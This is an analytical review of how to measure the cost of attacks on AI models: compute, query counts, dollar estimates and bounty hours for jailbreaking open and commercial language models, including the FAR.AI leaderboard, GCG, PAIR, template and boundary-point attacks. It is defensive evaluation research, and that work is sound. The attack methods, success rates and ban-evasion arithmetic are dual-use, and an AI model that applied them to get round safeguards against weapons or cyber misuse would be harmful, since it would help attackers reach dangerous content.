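Raff and colleagues acknowledge that a successful attack can cost far more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs *k* times as much, their equation gives

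*z* < *kpA* / (1 − *p* + *kp*)

When *k* is 10, a robust model in the same example is worthwhile even if its accuracy falls to about 86 per cent. The case against robust models is therefore much weaker where one successful attack could do great damage, as in catastrophic misuse.

The argument also depends on how likely attacks are. The researchers class white-box attacks as impractical for the average company and poisoning as unrealistic or impractical. They think other measures can deal with most attempts to extract models or data. That leaves evasion with limited access as the realistic threat. The researchers based these ratings on their own judgement rather than on counts of incidents.

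The researchers support their arguments by re-examining eight supposedly real-world cases. In one, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million. The researchers suggest that the office could have avoided much of the risk by registering people in person. In another, academics copied a commercial translation model for one pair of languages. Copying the whole product would have required repeating the attack more than 5,000 times, so a thief might as well have built a translation system from scratch.

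Robust training seemed most useful when intruders had already stolen data or when customers received a copy of the model that they could take apart. Developers of open-weight language models choose to be in the second situation. Raff and colleagues also make exceptions for governments, banks and successful companies whose models other businesses build on. The last group includes the leading language model developers, so the argument applies less well to them than to a shop that forecasts its own sales.

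### What changes with language models

The strongest attacks on image classifiers were automated and used gradients, so a criminal who didn't use gradients had a weaker attack. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported that people were better than automated methods at finding the worst attacks on language models. An attacker can follow the gradient by changing an image in tiny amounts, but text changes a whole token at a time. Harmfulness is also hard to express as a quantity that a program can maximise. People can try role-play or persuasion instead, so a simple tactic may also be the strongest one available.

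*How (not) to hack AI?*, a talk at a 2025 ICML workshop, argues that jailbreak research focuses disproportionately on computed attacks and has mostly ignored the very common attackers who work on a model over several messages. According to the talk, early research on hijacking AI agents also tended to make the wrong assumptions about the attacker, while newer benchmarks are more demanding.

Success rates are also less reliable for language models than for image classifiers. Anyone can check whether a classifier has mistaken a cat for a dog, but researchers usually ask another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that many such judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even when it is harmless. This makes attacks look more effective than they are. A defence can also look better than it is if it filters answers with a model similar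 to the judge, because the two tend to miss the same harmful answers. Companies also update closed models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a result.

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* recommends smaller, artificial problems on open models. For example, researchers could train a model to reveal a key only when it receives a secret input, then measure how well different attacks recover the key, so nobody would have to judge whether an answer was harmful. The paper defends white-box testing by arguing that academic research should mainly seek lasting insights into robustness, not protect today's products.

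It also admits that this could widen the gap between research and real threats. Attackers of commercial systems have to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model. Automated tests had also missed some very simple rewordings of harmful requests that worked on most leading models, and people found them by experimenting.

Rando and colleagues suggest that each paper should state whether its purpose is to investigate a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. This would settle part of the dispute about realism. A secret-key experiment may be an excellent way to compare search methods, but it is not a sound basis for estimating what a fraudster would pay to misuse a chatbot.

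### Attacks that nobody reports

Practitioners can report only the attacks they notice. Grosse and colleagues asked about this, but the answers were spread too evenly around the middle of a 100-point scale to be usable. The survey's evidence about access is stronger, since developers usually know whether strangers can query their system, but it covers only the routes developers know about. The researchers warn that the real threat may be greater.

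Searches of incident databases have a similar weakness. Suppose there are 50 attacks on a type of system in a year, and victims notice and publicly report one attack in 100. The database then has about a 60 per cent chance of containing no reports of these attacks. The absence of reports is even weaker evidence when the system is an AI agent released last month, because attackers have had little time to try anything and victims little time to notice.

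Unrealistic attacks can also uncover faults that easier attacks could exploit. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018, and got past seven of them. The defences were much weaker than their designers believed, even though few criminals would have done the same calculations. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses a gradient attack to represent an attacker who makes random changes to a file and keeps the best ones. The two searches may find similar weaknesses, but the random one could need many more attempts, which would add to the attacker's costs.

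Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers should study attackers with perfect knowledge, but they disagree with treating such attackers as a company's first priority. A company that follows their advice still has to keep checking which attacks are easiest, because its own improvements can change this. The phishers of July 2022 blurred logos because that was easy and sometimes worked. If detectors learned to read blurred logos, phishers would have a reason to try something harder. Raff and colleagues expect that if companies improve only their ordinary security, attacks on the models themselves will eventually become the easiest way in.

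## Experiments that count computation and queries

Attack success rates do not show which attack is easiest, because they do not measure effort. Suppose one model answers a harmful request at the first attempt, while another refuses nine times before answering. In a test that allows ten attempts, the attack success rate is 100 per cent for both. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *Risk Under Pressure* to argue that language models need what cryptographers call a work factor, the effort required to break a system. They measure it in floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer does to run a model. A TFLOP is a trillion of these operations.

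### Three ways to search for a jailbreak

The experiment compared three families of attack, of which only gradient search requires white-box access. Gradient search (represented by GCG) uses the target's weights to work out which changes to a piece of text would make a compliant answer more likely, then tests many of those changes and keeps the best. Rewriting attacks such as PAIR use a second language model to rephrase the request based on the target's refusal, then submit the new version. Template attacks put the request into ready-made wording, such as a role-play, without any calculation about the target.

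A model with *N* parameters needs about 2*NL* floating-point operations to process *L* tokens, so a 250-token reply from a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 3.5 TFLOPs. Each attempt with a template requires one reply from the target and a run of a judge model to check whether the reply is harmful. PAIR also runs a model to rewrite the prompt. Each step of GCG adds the equivalent of 131 forward passes of the target over the prompt, of which 128 test candidate changes and three compute the gradient.

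Ehghaghi and colleagues capped the number of attempts at various levels up to ten. For each cap, they plotted the share of requests that succeeded against the average computation spent per request, including failed requests. They call this a risk-compute curve and summarise it mainly by the computation at which the success rate first reaches 50 per cent.

The table gives that figure in TFLOPs for three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set.

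| Parameters | Gradient search (GCG) | Rewriting (PAIR) | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |

Moving from the smallest model to the largest multiplied the cost of gradient search (GCG) by 20, but the cost of template attacks by only 2.8. Templates still worked on 94 per cent of requests to the largest model within ten attempts, but a developer who tested only with GCG would conclude that it was much safer than the smallest.

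The figure of 2.8 probably understates the effect of model size on the compute templates need, because the total includes the judge model, which has 8 billion parameters whatever the target. By the paper's formula, a 250-token reply from the smallest model takes 0.25 TFLOPs, so judging must account for nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs. An attacker who read the replies instead of using a judge model would need compute only to generate them, and that compute rises 14-fold between the smallest and largest models even if the number of attempts stays the same. Templates would still need far less compute than gradient search.

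More training did not always increase the computation an attack needed. Tulu 3, another open-weight family, is available at several stages of training. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, templates needed 52.4 TFLOPs to reach a 50 per cent success rate. Two later stages, which trained it on people's preferences and on tasks with checkable answers, reduced this to 40.9 and then 25.7. A version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training took slightly more computation to attack with templates than the ordinary version, but GCG's success rate was higher on it, at 67 per cent rather than 36. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the extra training used attacks in natural language and so did not prepare the model for GCG's odd strings. On the same model, template attacks on requests about harassment took about five times as much computation as those about cybercrime.

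### What the computation figures leave out

The largest models in the experiment had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have. The ten-step limit also put gradient search at a disadvantage. GCG tested at most 1,280 candidate changes per request, about half a per cent of the 256,000 queries in the full run that Nasr and colleagues describe. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence.

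A bigger difficulty is that computation at this scale costs very little. A GCG run on 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, or roughly one to three minutes per request. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, the slowest run cost 10 cents per request. The other two families took half an hour to an hour for all 200 requests, which is half a cent to a cent each. A 17-fold difference in computation therefore comes to a few cents, and few attackers would choose a method on that basis. They would care much more about whether they had the weights. The totals also leave out the labour of inventing the templates.

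Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested how well GCG's strings transfer from an open-weight model to a closed one, with Qwen3-8B standing in for the closed model. The strings worked on 15 per cent of the HarmBench requests and 6 per cent of those in a second test set, and the success rate soon stopped rising with further computation. It is unclear how much computation transferring strings would save, because they came from a model with 8 billion parameters according to the paper's description of the set-up, but from one with 0.5 billion according to its results.

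### Why another comparison favours optimisation

Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) also counted operations in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, but their ranking is almost the reverse. They limited how unnatural an attacker's text could be, because a provider can easily filter out gibberish. To measure this, they counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. A prompt passes if no stretch of eight tokens contains too many rare pairs, and they set the threshold so that 99.9 per cent of ordinary text would pass.

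The researchers adapted five published attacks to this filter and ran them on ten open-weight models with up to 13 billion parameters. PRS, which makes random changes to a string and keeps those that bring the model closer to complying, had the highest success rate, averaging 82 per cent of requests. GCG succeeded on 24 per cent. AutoDAN and PAIR, which use a second model to write the text, succeeded on 19 per cent and 13 per cent respectively.

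Much of the disagreement comes from how much computation and how many attempts each study allowed the attacker. Against the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the median PRS attack used about 51,700 TFLOPs, roughly 130 times what GCG needed to reach 50 per cent on the Qwen model of similar size. An attack that is slow to start can outperform others when the limits are generous but fall behind when testing stops after ten attempts. PRS also wraps its string in a handwritten template, so it is partly a template attack, and the work of writing the template is not counted. Without PRS, optimisation attacks lead model-written attacks by only five percentage points.

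The two studies also judged success differently, which matters most for PAIR. *Risk Under Pressure* reports that PAIR succeeded on 97 per cent of requests against the largest Qwen2.5 model, but it succeeded on only 13 per cent on average in the study by Boreiko and colleagues. Their judge compared each answer with the original harmful request, while the judge in *Risk Under Pressure* was given the rewritten request. In one of that paper's examples, PAIR began with a question about downloading pirated files without getting caught and ended with one about sharing open-source software. The judge marked the answer as a success, though it gave the attacker nothing useful. The 97 per cent is therefore probably too high. Differences in the target models, and the safety instructions that Boreiko and colleagues gave to every model, may explain some of the remaining gap.

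The researchers also disagree about whether making attacks require more computation counts as protection. Boreiko and colleagues tried a filter that used the target model itself to decide whether text looked natural. PRS then needed 4.5 times as much computation but still succeeded on 62 per cent of requests, the same as with the simpler filter. They call this a false sense of security. Ehghaghi and colleagues think a defender should aim to make attacks demanding enough that realistic attackers give up. On a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second, the increase for PRS is from about nine minutes to 39 minutes. That would matter mainly to attackers who need many fresh jailbreaks.

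Defenders can also use more computation, by making the model reason for longer before it answers. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for a fixed amount of attacker effort the success rate tended towards zero as the model reasoned more. In some tests the success rate rose at first, because a model that did very little reasoning could not follow the attack. A provider pays for the extra reasoning on every customer's questions, while an attacker pays only for attacks.

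### Counting calls to the target

Outsiders don't know how many operations a closed model performs, but they can count the requests they send to it. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen et al., 2026) therefore uses calls to the target model as its main budget. Every black-box attack has to make these calls, and each one gives the provider a chance to detect the attack. Calls to the attacker's own helper model carry no such risk, so the paper counts them separately. Two attacks can use the same amount of computation even if one runs mostly on the helper model and the other sends the provider hundreds of suspicious messages.

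He and colleagues gave 11 attacks up to 100 target calls per request. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, an attack called TAP, in which a helper model explores a branching tree of rewrites, succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests within five calls. Best-of-N, which only makes random changes to spelling and capitalisation, succeeded on 43.5 per cent. By 100 calls, Best-of-N had reached 96 per cent and TAP 91.5. Which of the two attacks appears stronger therefore depends on how many calls a paper tests.

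Across five models, Best-of-N used an average of 42.5 calls per request and succeeded on 81 per cent of requests, or about 52 calls per success. ReNeLLM, which combines rewriting with ready-made frames, needed about four calls per success. If a provider closed accounts after 50 suspicious messages, an attacker would need about one account per success with Best-of-N, but would get about 12 successes from each account with ReNeLLM. ReNeLLM makes more calls to its helper model, but most attackers can get those much more easily than new accounts.

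Methods that need little computation did much worse on newer commercial models. With a limit of 20 calls, a set of eight code-based templates succeeded on 33 per cent of requests to GPT-5, and on 11 per cent for both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Best-of-N did not exceed 12 per cent on any of the three. He et al. then combined several low-computation techniques into a new attack, which succeeded on 85, 80 and 46 per cent of requests respectively. It used about seven calls per request on GPT-5, so an attacker who knew the method would need few queries. This count excludes the researchers' work in designing the attack, message length, API prices and conversations of more than one turn.

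In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) test 19 attacks and assume that every attacker sees only the model's text and sends a single message per attempt. But the number of attempts is equal only within each type of attack. It ranges from five for prompts that dictate the style of the answer to 80 for attacks written by another model, so success rates are not comparable across types.

Old role-play prompts, which anyone can copy for free, each succeeded on at most 1 per cent of requests to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, while plain requests succeeded on 7 and 5 per cent respectively. Luo and Han also tested layers of defences, and the strongest combination cut the attacks' success rate by 97 per cent on two older models. They had selected the attacks using undefended models and did not tune them to the defences. Nasr and colleagues' results suggest that a determined attacker would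 do better.

Reproducing a published attack is also taking less labour. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to turn 30 attacks from research papers into working code, in 28 minutes each on average. The reproduced success rates differed from the published ones by an average of 5.7 percentage points. For five of the attacks, versions made with the original code succeeded 86 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for versions made from the paper alone, so an attacker can still produce a usable attack when the code is withheld.

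Fang and colleagues ran all 30 attacks on ten models with the same judge but left each attack at its default settings, so their results do not compare attacks at equal effort. They do show why an average over attacks is a poor guide to risk. Against the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the attacks succeeded in only 9 per cent of attempts on average, and half of them never worked, but one succeeded 82 per cent of the time. An attacker who can try several methods will settle on that one.

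### How repeated attempts add up

If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each attempt has an independent 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 18 per cent after ten attempts, 87 per cent after 100 and 98 per cent after 200. A model that looks safe when researchers ask each question once may therefore be easy to break for anyone who can send a few hundred queries.

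The calculation fails if some harmful requests are harder than others. Suppose that four out of 100 requests succeed half the time and the other 96 never do. The average success rate per attempt is again 2 per cent, but after 100 attempts at each request the attacker has answers to four of them, not 87. Luo and Han's figures for plain requests to Claude Sonnet 4 are much closer to this case. Five attempts per request succeeded on 5 per cent of requests, and 80 attempts succeeded on 9 per cent. If every request had been equally vulnerable, 80 attempts would have succeeded on about 56 per cent.

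Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a way to predict the result of many attempts from a smaller test in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that each request has its own fixed chance of success and that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. If *S*(*n*) is the share of requests broken within *n* attempts, then for a larger number *N*

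*S*(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − *S*(*n*)) · (*n*/*N*)^*α*

The exponent *α* is smaller when more requests are very hard to break. If 80 per cent of requests are broken within 100 attempts and *α* is 0.5, the formula predicts 94 per cent after 1,000. Treating all requests as equally vulnerable would predict almost 100 per cent.

A small test can also lead researchers to underestimate an attack. A simpler method takes each request's success rate in the small test at face value, so if 100 attempts at a request all fail, it treats that request as impossible to break. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, this method predicted that random changes to the text would break 77 per cent of requests within 1,000 attempts. The true figure was 93 per cent, and Feng and colleagues' formula predicted 89. Over 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the formula was wrong by 1.7 percentage points on average and the simpler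 method by 12. In three of these combinations, the researchers counted the attempts needed to break 95 per cent of requests, which ranged from 223 to 484. They tested only two fairly small models, and the fitted curve applies only to the set of requests it was fitted to.

A Harvard group derived a more general rule. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, find that the share of requests still unbroken after *k* attempts falls roughly as

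*C* · *k*^(−*ν*) · *e*^(−*μk*)

Here *C*, *ν* and *μ* are constants for a given model and attack. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, *μ* is zero and only the slow middle term matters. With *ν* at 0.5, halving the number of unbroken requests then takes four times as many attempts. If the attack gives every request at least some minimum chance of success, the last term dominates. With a minimum of 2 per cent, about 34 more attempts halve the number. Adding an attack string moved a Llama model with 3 billion parameters into this faster pattern, but a stronger model, GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed in the slow one. Repeated attempts therefore seem to help much less against well-defended models, though this comparison covers only two models.

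Attackers can also combine prompt optimisation with repeated sampling. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one optimisation step can take up to 100 times as much computation as generating one more answer. Running fewer steps and then sampling 100 to 200 answers matched the harm of the usual method, with up to 100 times less computation in total. This reduction is a clear benefit only when the attacker runs the model on their own machine, because each extra answer from a commercial service would require another call to the target.

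All of these formulas assume that the attacker can keep trying under the same conditions. A model that always picks its most likely next word gives the same reply to the same prompt, so He and colleagues tried each fixed template only once. A provider may also close the account after 30 attempts, and someone who hides instructions in another person's email may get only one attempt. The published curves show averages over a list of requests, so someone who wants the answer to one particular, well-protected question may still get nothing from 1,000 attempts.

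## Experiments that price a break of commercial safeguards

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), published in July 2026 by the non-profit research group FAR.AI, estimates in dollars, rather than operations or queries, what an attacker would pay to get past four leading commercial models with all their safeguards in place. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for one model and $278 for another, while the same search found none for the other two. These amounts are API fees, the charges for using a model through a program instead of a chat window, so they cover only part of an attacker's budget.

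### How FAR.AI searched

Timm and colleagues broke known jailbreaks down into 67 building blocks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Twenty-three can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example inside a fictional document. The others strengthen or disguise the request, or follow up on the model's first answer. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested a sample. A program assembled 1,000 candidates at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) designed another 500.

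The team tested the candidates on 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half of the requests asked for technical details with little legitimate use, and half openly stated a harmful purpose. A smaller model scored each answer for compliance, relevance, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three tests to count as a success.

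Running 1,500 candidates on 360 requests for four models would take more than two million tests, so the team filtered the candidates in three stages for each model and domain. They first ran every candidate on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half. They ran these on 24 new requests and applied the same threshold. They then ran the remaining candidates on all 72 requests and counted those that succeeded on at least 75 per cent as universal jailbreaks for that model and domain.

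The first stage cheaply removes most weak candidates. If each attempt is independent, a candidate that works 75 per cent of the time has a 97 per cent chance of passing, while one that works 20 per cent of the time has a 6 per cent chance. The automatic scoring loses more good candidates than this stage. In the team's comparison with human judgements of 600 answers, it missed 24 per cent of the successes and wrongly accepted 2 per cent of the failures. The published counts of jailbreaks are therefore probably too low.

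### Results for four models

The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain.

| Model | Found among 1,000 random candidates | Found among 500 expert candidates | Average cost in the random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The average is the total spent on a model divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which implies that the random search cost about $3,650 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Expertise made far more difference than money. About 6 per cent of the random candidates worked on Grok 4.5, compared with 77 per cent of the expert's. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 2 and 46 per cent. Someone with the same experience would need to design only one or two candidates, but the averages of $58 and $278 exclude the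 cost of gaining that experience.

The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either of the two weaker models. Their providers' filters blocked more than 80 per cent of plain biology requests before the model answered, but no plain requests about explosives or cyberattacks. Such filters do not fully explain why jailbreaks fail, because GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every candidate even though its filters blocked almost no plain chemical requests. FAR.AI says in its launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that $58 is enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that works in every domain. The biology result contradicts this, and most of the jailbreaks from the random search worked in only one domain.

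Someone who wants a single answer may not need a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also sent each request ten times without any jailbreak. Grok 4.5 gave a harmful answer at least once to 15 of the 180 technical requests, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards is defined by the same building blocks. To meet it, a model must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to any known or easily discovered combination of these building blocks. Timm and colleagues do not treat passing as proof of security, because the standard excludes attacks that adapt to their target. They consider failing more informative, because other companies already use publicly described defences against the attacks it covers.

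The security company F5 found a similar ranking in separate tests. *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 entered F5's security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. The newer Grok 4.7 ranks third in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, so the $58 figure may already be a poor guide to current Grok models.

In November 2026, FAR.AI tested the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro separately from the leaderboard. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that the model complied with 0.3 per cent of direct harmful requests. When they began its answer with the same short text every time, it complied with up to 99.4 per cent. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can do this without an account that a provider could close.

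### Estimating the cost of one jailbreak

An attacker usually needs only one jailbreak, so the average cost of finding dozens can mislead. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the cost for an attacker who tests candidates in random order and stops at the first universal jailbreak:

cost = *c* · [*K*₁ + *s*(*K*stat − *K*₁)] · (*V*/*W*) · *R*

Here *c* is the average price of one attempt. The attacker screens each candidate on *K*₁ requests, and *s* is the average chance that a candidate passes. Each candidate that passes goes through a longer test of *K*stat requests, including the first *K*₁. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average number of attempts per candidate.

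Of the *V* candidates in the pool, *W* are expected to pass both tests, so the attacker has to try about *V*/*W* candidates to find one that passes. *R* corrects for near-copies among the candidates.

Timm and colleagues set *K*₁ at 8 and *K*stat at 103. They chose 103 because it gives an 80 per cent chance of accepting a jailbreak that works 85 per cent of the time, and at most a 5 per cent chance of accepting one that works 75 per cent of the time.

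In an example with otherwise invented inputs, each attempt costs 3 cents and 5 per cent of candidates pass the screening. Each candidate then takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts. If 10 in 1,000 candidates are expected to pass both tests, the attacker has to try about 100 to find one that does. With a redundancy correction of 2, the estimate is $0.03 × 12.75 × 100 × 2 = $76.50. An attacker who skipped the screening and made all 103 attempts on every candidate would pay about $618.

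The redundancy correction, *R*, depends on how many building blocks the successful candidates share. For ten jailbreaks, it ranges from 1 if they have nothing in common to 10 if they are identical. The correction is questionable for an attacker who draws at random from the same pool, because a draw is as likely to hit one of ten similar jailbreaks as one of ten different ones. It makes more sense for an attacker whose own pool might lack the shared technique, or for a provider that could block all ten with one fix.

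| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

Screening makes the search about five to eleven times cheaper. The relative cost of each domain also depends on the measure. FAR.AI's launch statement lists cyber as the cheapest domain for Grok 4.5, at an average of $24 per jailbreak, but cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in this table. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were variations on the same techniques, which the redundancy correction penalises.

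The estimates also rise when the attacker wants more confirmation. A criminal with five questions has little reason to pay for 103 tests. When Timm and colleagues varied the number of tests and the other settings, the dollar amounts changed considerably, but Grok 4.5 was always cheaper to break than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Why "more than $14,200" is not a price

The leaderboard lists the cost as more than $14,200 where the search found no universal jailbreak. The formula cannot produce an estimate in these cases, because *W* is close to zero and the cost becomes infinite. Timm and colleagues instead set *W* to about 3, following a statistical rule of thumb called the rule of three. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, the chance of 1,000 failures in a row would be about 5 per cent. After 1,000 failures, a researcher can therefore be 95 per cent confident that no more than 3 in 1,000 candidates work,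 and that an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average.

This reasoning assumes that the pool contains a working jailbreak. If none of the 100 million combinations works, the search would fail however much an attacker spent. A working jailbreak of another kind might cost much less than $14,200. The bound also applies to the average cost, so some attackers could pay less. If 3 in 1,000 candidates worked, 63 per cent of attackers would succeed within 333 attempts, and 3 per cent would succeed within ten.

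The $14,200 bound provides little information about any particular model, because it is the same for Grok 4.5 in biology as for Claude Fable 5 in every domain, with or without screening. Under the formula, a model-specific bound should change with the model's API price and the number of tests per candidate. It is safer to read "$14,200" as "none found". FAR.AI's claim that the cost of breaking leading models varies more than a hundredfold is based on comparing this bound with the average costs for the weaker models, so it is not a ratio of two measured prices.

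Other researchers found jailbreaks for the two models that resisted the search. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that obtained help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Claude Fable 5 at its launch, down from 91 on Claude Opus 4.8. Hall's count is not based on FAR.AI's test of universality, so it does not contradict the leaderboard's count of zero.

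### Costs missing from the estimates

Timm and colleagues state that their estimates assume an attacker who already has their toolkit. To build one, someone must collect techniques, turn them into interchangeable parts and write software to test the results. If this took a programmer four weeks at $2,000 a week, the first jailbreak in the worked example would cost over $8,000 instead of $76.50. If a group of 100 shared the toolkit, it would add only $80 to each member's costs.

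Replacing banned accounts could also cost more than the API fees. The attacker in the example sends about 2,550 requests, nearly all of them openly or recognisably harmful. If the provider closed an account after 50 such requests and each account cost $5, the attacker would need 51 accounts, for $255. Identity checks could make replacement accounts much harder to get.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a good answer. FAR.AI used a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to help compile its lists of expected details. An attacker could do the same, but then the commercial model would be worth breaking only if it gave better help than the open one.

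### An adaptive attack with a small bill

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks partly because repeated searches against a live model would have been too expensive for so many candidates and requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) shows that the API fees for one such search can be small. Its automated attack, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, receives no feedback except whether the provider's filter blocked each request.

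The researchers spent $330 and used 660,000 queries to find a universal jailbreak for the filters protecting Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse in November 2025. They spent $210 and used 800,000 queries to find one for the equivalent input filter on GPT-5. Both fees are close to FAR.AI's average for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but the Claude search used about 260 times as many queries as the worked example above.

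Those queries would expose a real attacker to detection. The filters flagged many of them, but the researchers' accounts were exempt from bans. If a provider flagged a tenth of the 660,000 queries and closed an account after every 50 flags, the attacker would use up 1,320 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts would cost $6,600, or 20 times the API fees. Davies and colleagues recommend that providers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, since checking each one separately is unlikely to stop the attack.

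Development took months of specialist work, and the attack also relied on a jailbreak that people had found to get past the model's own refusal training. On API fees alone, the attack would fit RAND's lowest category of attacker, a single person with up to $1,000. With labour included, the original development is closer to the third category, which allows ten professionals several months. Davies and colleagues withheld some details, and experienced engineers who tried to rebuild the attack from the public paper had to do substantial further research.

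### Hours of red-teaming

The filters on Claude Sonnet 4.5 are among what Anthropic calls Constitutional Classifiers, models trained to recognise harmful exchanges using a written list of permitted and forbidden content. Anthropic has mainly tested them by paying people to try to break them, which gives evidence about skilled labour that API fees cannot provide.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such tests. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Nobody succeeded, despite a reward of up to $15,000. However, the protected model was a prototype that refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run.

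Anthropic then opened a more practical version to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent a total of about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them, including one team, got answers to all eight questions, and one of the four had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic points out that the test was easier than a real attack because participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, and because the company did not update the classifiers during the week.

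*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. The paper calls a jailbreak high-risk if it gets the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give, and universal if it does so for all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks | Time reported by finders |
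|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 27 hours on average for a universal jailbreak |
| Answers checked together with questions | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 100 hours for the universal jailbreak |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 33 hours on average for a high-risk jailbreak |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 30 hours for the high-risk jailbreak |

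The final version faced an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. Its rate of high-risk jailbreaks per attempt was the lowest of the four, but too few jailbreaks were found to be sure that it is stronger. If its true rate had been the same as the second system's, 198,000 attempts would have produced at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48 per cent of the time. Even at the first system's rate, this would happen about 12 per cent of the time. The table shows zero universal jailbreaks for the third system because it counts only those found in the bounty programme. Experts working outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools.

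The estimated price depends on whose hours are counted. At an assumed $100 an hour, the person who found the one high-risk jailbreak in the final version did $3,000 of work, while all the participants together did $173,600. The lower figure applies to a skilled attacker who happens to choose a promising approach, and it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. The higher figure is closer to what a group would pay if it could not tell in advance which of its members would succeed.

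Effort also varies with the subject. Davies reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content.

### What a bounty reveals

Companies also offer bounties to people who report universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) promised $25,000 for the first prompt that got the model to answer all ten of its biology and chemistry questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered the same sum for a prompt that got answers to five biology questions. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent for approved applicants. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Cunningham and colleagues report a later maximum of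 $35,000.

The company chooses these rewards and may raise them to attract more participants, so they don't reliably measure the price of a jailbreak. The tasks also change. OpenAI paid the same for five questions as for ten, and without knowing how hard the questions were, we can't tell whether the price per unit of effort rose or fell.

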